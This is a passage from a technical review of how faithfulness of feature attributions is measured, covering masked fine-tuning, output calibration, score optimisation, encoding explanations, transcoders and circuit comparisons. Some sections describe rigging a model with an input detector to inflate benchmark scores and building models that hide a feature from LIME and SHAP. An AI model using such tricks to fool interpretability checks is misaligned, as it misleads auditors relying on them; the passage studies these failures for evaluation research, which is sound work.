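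For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. F-Fidelity did at least as well as the other measures in every row, but still did poorly for LayerCAM. In three of the five rows, random removal was enough without fine-tuning. In these experiments, all four measures recovered the order perfectly when they removed the unselected pixels instead. On text, ordinary removal was already nearly perfect, which fits the smaller effect of masking on text classifiers.

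This test has the same limit as comparing real explanations with random ones, and it doesn't show that the original heatmaps were faithful. The copy can also differ from the model it replaces. Fine-tuning lowered one vision transformer's accuracy on intact images from 50% to 47% and raised a boiler-fault detector's from 82% to 86%. Training with heavier masks made a copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original model's predictions. An explanation could therefore score well on the copy and still be wrong about the original model.

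### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, corrects the model's outputs without changing its weights. It multiplies the class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They fit the matrix and constants so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the full input. This takes much less computation than retraining and works on any model that provides its class scores. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency after the correction.

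That improvement is weak evidence of better explanations. An explanation scores well on sufficiency when the model keeps its original answer after masking, and MCal trains the corrected model to keep that answer, so the scores of random explanations might improve too. The correction also can't separate the effect of a strange input from the effect of lost evidence. If the mask covers the tumour, the corrected model is still trained to predict "tumour".

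### Agreement and validity

A definition published in August 2026 makes familiarity with the perturbations part of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define an attribution as faithful for a given set of interventions if it satisfies both agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of every intervention to within a chosen tolerance ξ:

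|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the actual change in the model's raw score for an output, and Δ̂ℓ is the change predicted from the attribution. Validity means that training included these interventions or explicitly regularised the model's response to them.

Agreement is similar to low infidelity, but it limits every error instead of the average squared error. If every error is at most ξ, infidelity is at most ξ², but low infidelity still allows a few large errors. Validity also restricts μ, which infidelity does not. For the network p + 2u, the explanation (1, −1) has perfect agreement on single removals but fails validity, because the training data included no applicant with one figure missing. An outside auditor may be unable to check validity, since it depends on how the developer trained the model.

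Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs applied the definition to Steerling-8B, a language model. It learns by filling in masked tokens, which are words or parts of words, so it has seen masks during training. To score an input token, they use Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline, moving one token at a time from the mask's internal vector to the token's own. With enough steps, the score equals the effect of masking that token alone, so infidelity is zero when μ masks single tokens. It may not be zero when several tokens are masked together. Also, a model that has learned to fill gaps from context may hardly react when one of two redundant words is masked, much like the network that returns max(p, t).

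The main interpretability results for Steerling-8B concern concepts inside the model, not input tokens. Just before producing its output, the model represents its internal state as a sum of about 33,000 labelled concepts, a larger number of unlabelled ones and a residual. The output scores are linear in this sum, so the effect of changing a concept's contribution at that stage can be predicted exactly. Concepts accounted for about 88% of the magnitude of the output scores, but this figure includes the unlabelled concepts, whose meaning nobody specified. A language model rated how well each concept's label matched the words the concept promotes, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5. In smaller versions of the model, both measures improved as computing power increased.

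Exact agreement at that stage didn't make the model easy to control. In an experiment near the end of pretraining, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector at earlier layers, where the exact sum doesn't apply. This made the concept appear more strongly in the text than prompting for it did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the quality of the text was lower (0.97 against 1.59).

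Madsen and colleagues gradually increased the proportion of masked tokens in training towards 80%. Performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked when about half were masked and then fell by roughly a quarter. They concluded that they had masked too much.

### Effects on infidelity

None of these five papers reports infidelity among its main results. Hase and colleagues used sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and Sridhar and colleagues used sufficiency and a measure of robustness. Cai and colleagues measured accuracy, as did *F-Fidelity*. So there is little direct evidence of how much these remedies would improve least-infidelity explanations.

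Lower infidelity after training on masked inputs wouldn't be enough to show an improvement, because infidelity can also fall when masking changes the outputs less. A better test would be to train several models from different random seeds, with and without masked inputs, and check whether masked training made the models' lowest-infidelity explanations more similar to each other.

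## Explanations optimised directly for a score

Training a model or choosing an explanation to do well on a measure can make the measure less informative, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The least-infidelity explanation is an obvious candidate for this problem because its infidelity is low by construction. However, most experiments on the problem optimise comprehensiveness, sufficiency or correlations instead of infidelity, so their results apply to infidelity only where the measures work in the same way.

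### Searching for the best order of words

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) asks why anyone would use an explanation that doesn't maximise comprehensiveness or sufficiency if these scores represent an explanation's quality. The paper's versions of both scores average the fall in the model's output over every step as words are removed or added in order of their attributions, so only the order of the words affects the result. A 19-word sentence has about 10¹⁷ possible orders, too many to try.

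Zhou and Shah therefore use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time. It tries every word in first place and keeps the best few candidates, then tries every remaining word in second place after each of them, and so on. The number of candidates it keeps is the beam size. Beam search can score an unfinished order because each step adds its own term to the total.

Suppose a bank gives applicants 3 points for supplying a payslip, a tax return or both, and 1 point for a reference. An applicant with all three documents has 4 points. Removing the reference, then the payslip, then the tax return gives cumulative falls of 1, 1 and 4 points. Removing the payslip, then the tax return, then the reference gives 0, 3 and 4, and so higher comprehensiveness. With a beam size of 1, a search for the highest comprehensiveness removes the reference first and never finds an order with the higher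 comprehensiveness. With a beam size of 2, it also keeps an order that starts with the payslip or the tax return, and finds one.

Beam search expresses the resulting ranking as scores of 3, 2 and 1. These scores are poor predictions of what happens when one document is missing. The actual falls are 0, 0 and 1, so the infidelity is 13/3, or about 4.3. Even the best rescaling only reduces it to 0.31, barely below the 0.33 for scoring every document zero. Maximising comprehensiveness and minimising infidelity are therefore different goals, even on a model this small.

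Zhou and Shah tested the search on a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences, with comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the target and a beam size of 100. The table also shows two measures that the search didn't target.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Words to remove before the answer changes (lower is better) | Rank correlation with single-word removals (higher is better) |
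|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Beam search did best on both target measures and on the share of words to remove. It took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME, and with a beam size of 1 it took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME. But on the last measure, the closest of the four to infidelity, beam search did worse than LIME. Occlusion gets a perfect 1 on that measure because it scores each word by removing only that word.

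The search might also have overfitted to quirks of the model, by ranking a word highly because removing it happens to matter in one unusual fragment of the sentence. Zhou and Shah checked for this by adding noise to the rankings. The beam-search scores fell slightly faster than the others but were still better on comprehensiveness even after many words had changed places, so any overfitting was mild.

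### A test with planted words

A better check is whether the optimised explanations find features that the model is known to use. Zhou and Shah assigned random labels to the reviews and planted words that revealed the labels. They added a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" to some reviews and a whole sentence to others, and in the rest they changed common words by a rule, such as by replacing "a" or "an" with "the". They planted text either in both classes or only in the positive one. The table shows precision, the share of planted words that an explanation ranked at the top.

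| Planted text | Beam search | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One word, positive class only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| A sentence, positive class only | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Replaced words, positive class only | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Beam search had a clear advantage only for sentences planted in the positive class. In that case, removing the sentence turns a positive review into a typical negative one, so the model's answer changes. When both classes have a planted sentence, removing it produces a kind of review the model never saw in training. Zhou and Shah likewise attribute the weaker results to a mismatch between the removals and the planted rule.

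These results are better than Goodhart's law would suggest, since optimising the scores didn't ruin the explanations. But the large lead on comprehensiveness didn't carry over to finding the right words. Zhou and Shah didn't optimise infidelity. They suggest gradient descent for measures that depend on the size of the attributions, but infidelity doesn't need it because a regression gives the exact minimum.

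### One optimum for ten measures

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to produce explanations that score well on ten measures of faithfulness at once. Their theorem appears to show that a single attribution can be best on all ten, which seems to contradict the proof that measures of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders.

The two results are compatible because the theorem makes a strong assumption: one attribution gives the highest possible correlation between predicted and actual effects for every collection of feature subsets. The proof compares two subsets at a time and shows that removing the one whose scores have the larger sum must have at least as large an effect as removing the other. Removing features in order of score therefore removes the most influential ones at every step, which also scores well on measures based on removal order.

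The four-feature model from the proof of conflict violates this assumption. Removing feature 1 has a larger effect than removing feature 3 (12 against 2), and removing feature 2 has a larger effect than removing feature 4 (3 against 1). To match both comparisons, an attribution must give features 1 and 2 a higher total score than features 3 and 4. But removing 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, while removing 1 and 2 together lowers it by only 14, so no attribution can match all three comparisons.

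Even the AND bank, which requires both a payslip and a tax return, violates the assumption. Its score falls by 0 when nothing is removed, by 1 when the payslip is removed, and by 1 when both documents are removed. To correlate perfectly with these falls, an explanation must give the tax return an attribution of zero. If the tax return is removed first instead, the payslip's attribution must be zero, so an explanation that gives either document a positive attribution can't meet both requirements. The theorem shows what would follow if an ideal attribution existed, but for models with interacting features it often doesn't.

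### How DeepFaith performed

DeepFaith first generates explanations with existing methods, discards near-duplicates and keeps only the explanations that pass a threshold on all ten measures. A transformer learns to imitate these, and training then gradually shifts towards maximising the correlation between predicted and actual effects. Guo and colleagues found that correlation alone was a poor training target. On film reviews classified by a transformer, training for it alone gave a correlation of 0.02 on one of the measures, compared with 0.16 for the full procedure.

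Guo and colleagues compared DeepFaith with 8 to 14 other methods on 12 tasks involving images, text and tables. It had the best average rank across ten measures on every task, though it tied for first on the two news tasks. One of the measures is called infidelity, but they calculate it as a correlation, so it ignores the size of the scores and higher is better. The table shows this measure for the text and tabular tasks. An LSTM is an older type of network for processing sequences.

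| Task | DeepFaith's average rank | DeepFaith's "infidelity" correlation | Best other method's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 2.3 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 2.1 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| News topics, LSTM | 2.9 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| News topics, transformer | 2.7 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Age group from health data | 1.8 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| Sales channel from purchases | 1.8 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

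On all four text tasks, the explainer with the best average rank was far from the best on the measure most similar to infidelity. On news topics with a transformer, it ranked last of nine. An explainer can therefore rank well on average but do poorly on the measure that matters for a particular question.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Guo and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten samples per explanation, although some inputs had 500 words. On the health data, all eight rival methods had negative correlations, including occlusion, which directly measures the effect of removing features. An error in the set-up, such as explaining the wrong class, could produce this pattern. The detailed results for two image tasks are identical even though the images and models differ, so at least one set must be a mistake.

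Once trained, DeepFaith takes less than four milliseconds per explanation and no longer needs access to the model. If someone replaced the model's weights with random ones, DeepFaith would therefore produce the same explanations until someone retrained it, and so would fail the randomisation test.

### Raising scores by changing the model

The search and DeepFaith both change the explanation and leave the model alone. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) instead changed the model, and raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing the predictions or the explanations on ordinary inputs.

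Their method works because the two measures run the model on incomplete text, which is easy to distinguish from a normal review. They added a detector that recognises whether the input is an original review, only its highlighted words, or the review without them. The system returns the model's usual output for original reviews and whatever confidence gives the best score for the other two.

On Movies, a set of film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention, the weights that a transformer assigns to words as it processes them. It rose from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words, which is higher than any of the real explanations had scored before the change. Sufficiency had less room to improve, because the original model was already about 86% confident when shown only the highlighted words. It rose by an average of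 0.05 on Movies and 0.20 on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions.

Hsia and colleagues conclude that the measures aren't suitable as benchmarks. Their results most undermine comparisons between systems that each come with their own model. If the model is fixed and only the explanations differ, nobody can use this trick, and Zhou and Shah's results still hold. Even then, a high score may come from how the model happens to treat incomplete text.

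Infidelity, which Hsia and colleagues didn't test, has the same weakness because it also depends on the model's outputs for perturbed inputs. The bank's income networks with the unused unit u are a small example. One network can give every real applicant the same score as the other does, yet the same attribution can have zero infidelity for one and high infidelity for the other. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can build a model so that perturbation-based explanations miss a feature it uses.

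### Explanations that encode the answer

Optimisation can also produce an explanation that signals the answer without giving a reason for it, which researchers call encoding. Suppose a doctor's software highlights a patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and hair colour whenever a cold is likely. Anyone who knew this code could tell the diagnosis from the highlighted feature, although neither feature is evidence for it. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) use this example to introduce encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*.

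Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector picks a few features of each input, and a predictor predicts the class from those features alone. When the selector could pick only one pixel of an MNIST digit, the predictor was still 96.0% accurate. One pixel of a handwritten digit doesn't contain enough information for that accuracy. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the pixel's position, which the predictor then used.

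To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels hidden. It isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn the code. Given the single pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X was only 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on randomly hidden features for the same reason. EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate on REAL-X's selections.

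Separate training doesn't remove every kind of encoding. A feature can determine which other features matter, and an explanation's selection can depend on that feature without including it. For example, the level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's survival. An explanation that highlights only the scan leaves out the troponin level, which is the reason the scan was selected.

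Under Puli and colleagues' definition, which covers both kinds, an explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label even when those features' values are already known. In their tests, REAL-X also encoded when it could select only one feature. On at least 80% of simulated inputs, it selected the feature that determined the label and left out the feature that made the selected one relevant.

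EVAL-X can therefore miss encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode, but that an encoding explanation can still outscore one that doesn't. Hsia and colleagues exploited this gap by highlighting the words in the review that were most typical, in the training data, of the classifier's predicted label. With ten words, EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. The highlighted words predict sentiment but don't show which words the classifier used.

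Puli and colleagues' alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information that the selection adds. They applied it to the language model Llama 3, which judged reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The prompt asked Llama 3 to select every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

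### Can a least-infidelity explanation encode?

Minimising infidelity is much less likely to produce a single-pixel code. L2X could produce one because its predictor was trained to decode it. Infidelity uses no trained predictor and instead measures how badly the scores predict changes in the fixed model's output. If an explanation gives a high score to an irrelevant white pixel, it predicts that the output will fall when μ removes that pixel. The output doesn't fall, so infidelity rises.

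Black pixels are an exception when the baseline is black, because their scores don't affect infidelity under the original formula. A network trained to produce attributions with low infidelity could write the digit's name across the black background without being penalised. Choosing the shortest vector that solves the regression prevents this by setting those scores to zero.

Jethani and colleagues also warn that a network trained to output a linear model for each input could encode the label in the coefficients. This risk is greater when the coefficients only have to reproduce the label than when they have to predict a fixed model's response to many perturbations.

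Features that determine which others matter are harder to handle. Puli and colleagues describe data with three features, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label usually matches a if c is 1, and b if c is 0. Suppose a model has learned this exactly, so its output is 0.9 when the relevant feature is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. The table shows the effect of setting one feature at a time to 0.

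| Input (a, b, c) | Output | Fall without a | Fall without b | Fall without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

When μ removes one feature at a time, these falls are the contributions that minimise infidelity, bringing it to zero. For the first input, the explanation correctly includes c. For the second, it includes only a, because when c is removed the model switches to b, which is also 1, so the output doesn't fall.

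Under Puli and colleagues' definition, the second explanation encodes if the features with non-zero scores count as selected. The model's average output is 0.7 across inputs where a is 1. But the explanation selects a alone only when all three features are 1, and the output is then 0.9. So the selection gives information about b and c that the value of a doesn't provide.

Removing more features at once doesn't help. If μ removes every possible combination equally often, the least-infidelity contributions for (1, 1, 1) become 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so c still scores zero, although the residual infidelity of about 0.09 shows that the fit is imperfect. The feature c makes a count and stops b from counting, and for this input the two effects cancel. Scoring groups of features would reveal both effects, with 0.8 for a and c together and −0.8 for b and c together.

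## Tests against the model's internal computation

Effects can also cancel inside a network and never show in its output. Suppose one network returns a. A second network computes g(b) in two hidden units and returns a + g(b) − g(b), which also equals a. As with the two banks' loan programs, the least-infidelity explanation is the same for both networks because their outputs are identical. If μ varies a and b enough to determine the scores, this explanation gives a slope of 1 for a and 0 for b, with zero infidelity.

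An engineer who can change the hidden units can tell the networks apart. Let a = 4, b = 3 and g(b) = b².

| Change | Output of the network that returns a | Output of a + g(b) − g(b) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Change b from 3 to 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Change only the added copy of g(b) from 9 to 1 | No such unit | −4 |

The AND and OR banks were easier to separate because their outputs differ when a single document is missing. Here, no input perturbation would help, and neither would more samples or interaction terms. Low infidelity alone therefore can't show how a model reaches its output.

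### Is a score of zero wrong?

The zero for b would be correct under the axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients. One axiom assigns zero to any feature the function doesn't mathematically depend on. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks with the same outputs for all inputs.

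Their case for implementation invariance starts from the definition of attribution, which is to assign credit for an output to the input features, regardless of how the network is built. They add that a network often has more weights than it needs, so two training runs can arrive at the same function with different weights. Scores that differed between those runs would partly reflect the random starting point. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly warns that, without this axiom, attributions may encode unimportant details of a model's structure.

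Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks' internal values differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both output zero, so their outputs always match. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline back through the layers, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for h. Its scores depend on the implementation because the networks subtract the 1 at different stages, but nobody could work out that difference from the scores.

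SHAP and SmoothGrad satisfy the axiom that models with identical outputs must receive identical explanations, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). So does any least-infidelity explanation calculated exactly from a model's outputs. Whether this is a strength depends on the model assumption, which holds that models making the same predictions use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg derive from this assumption the rule that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. If the assumption is false, giving both models the same explanation can hide a real difference in their reasoning.

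Researchers who study networks' internal computation usually reject the assumption that matching a model's behaviour makes an explanation faithful. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) requires a faithful interpretation to reflect the model's internal decision process as well as match its behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) applies this criticism to LIME. It represents what LIME tests as a causal model with only two variables, an input and an output, and concludes that LIME reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between them. The same criticism applies to infidelity, which also tests only how the output changes with the input.

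One side asks whether b affects the output, and the other asks whether the network computes anything from b. Changing b never changes the output, so zero is the right answer to the first question but the wrong answer to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues don't claim to answer the second question, which concerns what they call "the logic employed by the network". Giving b a non-zero score wouldn't fix the omission, because it would predict a change in output that never happens.

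Finding g(b) inside the network wouldn't prove that the network uses it, either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. The zero is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether b has affected any decisions, but not for an engineer who plans to compress the network, because deleting one of the two hidden units would leave a + g(b) or a − g(b).

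### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of networks less contrived than the cancelling network. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from each generation. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same architecture, from random weights, to copy those colours.

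The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their hidden layers differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. In the trained copy, the symmetry appears only at the output, and changing single weights distorts the skull. These internal differences therefore help predict how modifying each network will change its output, even though they aren't visible in the original image.

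Kumar and colleagues didn't calculate attributions, but their results imply that any attribution has almost the same infidelity for both networks if μ moves the pixel to other positions in the image. If μ changes the distance from the centre but not the coordinates, the input describes an impossible position, and the two networks' outputs may differ. That difference would resemble the one caused by the unused unit in the bank's income networks. It would arise because training had left the outputs for such inputs undetermined, and it wouldn't show that one network represents symmetry.

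### Changing internal values

An explanation of the internal computation should predict what happens when someone changes that computation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a test of this for explanations that are simplified causal models. The tester runs the explanation on one input, replaces some of its internal values with the values they take on a second input, and makes the corresponding swap inside the network. The explanation passes if its output still matches the network's.

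The choice of perturbations remains a problem in this test. Swapping a tenth of the internal values on average and swapping half of them test different claims, as do different choices of μ. The test also changes only the parts of the network that the explanation represents, so if an explanation left out both copies of g(b), no swap would reveal the omission.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of internal changes in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model's eighth layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

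Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network (MLP). Attribution methods then scored how much each feature contributed to the probe's output. To measure causal effects, they steered 116 features one at a time, increasing each feature's activation inside GPT-2 and recording how far this shifted the model's next-word prediction towards "wonderful" or "awful".

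The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects, calculated without their signs (importance) and with them (direction). An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
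| MLP | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| MLP | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests remained significant after correction for the linear probe, and two of seven for the MLP. But the three attribution methods are mathematically identical on a linear probe, so only two of four distinct tests remained significant there. The significant importance correlations are also modest. A correlation of 0.256 means the ranking of the scores accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranking of the effects.

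No test remained significant when the experiment was repeated with ten random selections of 20 features. Across these selections, the average importance correlation for SHAP on the linear probe was 0.264, almost the same as for all 116 features. The lack of significance is limited evidence against the methods, because 20 features are too few to detect a correlation of this size reliably.

The near-zero directional result for the linear probe probably comes from averaging the SHAP scores. A feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. Steering adds a positive amount to each feature, so the direction of its effect depends on the slope of the output with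 respect to that feature. The probe's weights are slopes, which may be why they predicted direction much better than the SHAP scores did.

Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging and are closer to what infidelity measures. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these scores with the effect of switching off features that were active in the sentence. The directional correlations were positive but small, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the MLP.

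They also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a short clause containing a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a changed feature above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, the figure was 52%, about the same as guessing. Similarly, attribution methods detected the presence of a planted watermark better than its absence.

This study bears on infidelity only by analogy, because it didn't measure infidelity and its scores explain the probes, while the effects come from GPT-2. For the linear probe, SHAP's scores for a sentence have zero infidelity when μ replaces features with their average activations. The scores then predict exactly how these replacements change the probe's output, but GPT-2 doesn't necessarily use the features the way the probe does.

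A direct test would treat the 116 features as the inputs and GPT-2's later layers as the model. If μ steered one feature at a time by a fixed amount, the explanation with the least infidelity would match the measured effects exactly, by construction. An explanation that minimises infidelity can therefore describe the effects of internal features as well as input features, but it would still leave out how the later layers combine the internal features.

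### Replacement layers that take shortcuts

Some researchers replace parts of a network with simpler components and base the explanation on those. A transcoder, for example, predicts a layer's output from its input, using features that are mostly inactive on any given input. Training rewards it for accurate outputs and few active features, but not for computing the outputs the way the original layer does.

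*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), which Olah describes as very preliminary, shows how a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output through a different mechanism. The original layer returns the absolute value of each number in its input, using two ReLU units per number. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same mechanism. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer at once. Using one active feature instead of three lowered the training penalty, but the original layer had not memorised any answers.

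Suppose the memorised feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 for the repeated input, and the transcoder adds it to each of the first three outputs. The outputs are correct for that input, but raising x₂ by 0.1 raises all three by 0.1, whereas in the original layer only the second rises. Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's slopes as well as its outputs. In his toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

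Infidelity could detect this shortcut. The transcoder's slopes for the first output are (1, 1, 1), but the correct slopes are (1, 0, 0). If μ adds small independent noise with variance σ² to each number, the wrong slopes have an infidelity of 2σ² and the correct ones have zero. Perturbations reveal the shortcut because it matches the layer on the training data but not on nearby inputs. They can't distinguish a + g(b) − g(b) from the simpler network, because the two match on every input.

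In a second toy example, from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a transcoder skips a step in the original network's computation. Its features can write directly to later layers. The original network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. The transcoder reproduced every value for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its eight active first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. In the original network, disabling the second-layer neuron destroys that answer.

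Readers of the version on LessWrong, an online forum, disagreed about whether this matters. One said he cared about such errors only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than the 16 in the training data. The reply was that two programs can multiply numbers by different methods and still agree on every input. This is the same disagreement as the one over implementation invariance, but about circuits instead of scores.

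Testing more inputs doesn't always identify the right mechanism. *How far can observation take us* describes networks trained to compute XOR that were small enough to test every subcircuit, meaning every selection of neurons and connections. Several subcircuits gave the right answer for all four inputs. Adding noise and using much larger input values didn't settle which was best. In one network, the subcircuit that did better with noise did worse on the larger values.

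These experiments evaluate replacement layers and subcircuits, not attributions, so they too are relevant to infidelity mainly by analogy. Like infidelity, they use agreement between outputs to judge which explanation is good.

### Attributions compared with a known circuit

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, compared attributions with a circuit that earlier researchers had identified in GPT-2 Small by intervening on the model's internal connections. When a prompt introduces Alice and Bob and ends with "Bob gave a drink to", the circuit supplies "Alice", the name that appears only once. The circuit contains 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

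The UNPACK method passes credit for the predicted word backwards through the network's components to the words of the prompt. It recovered three known connections in the circuit. The expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of cases, usually among the top three. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the words also followed their roles in the circuit rather than the particular names.

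However, a large contribution didn't always mean that a component mattered for the task. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit for every prompt, including control prompts without a repeated name. Components of the known circuit in the third to seventh layers appeared among the traced contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Chen and colleagues could separate the two groups only by comparing prompts with and without the repeated name.

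The success of UNPACK doesn't carry over to least-infidelity explanations, because UNPACK uses the network's internal values and infidelity doesn't. Suppose μ replaces one name at a time with a new one. Replacing either "Bob" removes the repetition, so the two occurrences might well get similar scores. Those scores would correctly show that the answer depends on both occurrences, but not that some heads detect the repetition and others act on it. The earlier researchers found this by changing the connections between heads while keeping the words the same.
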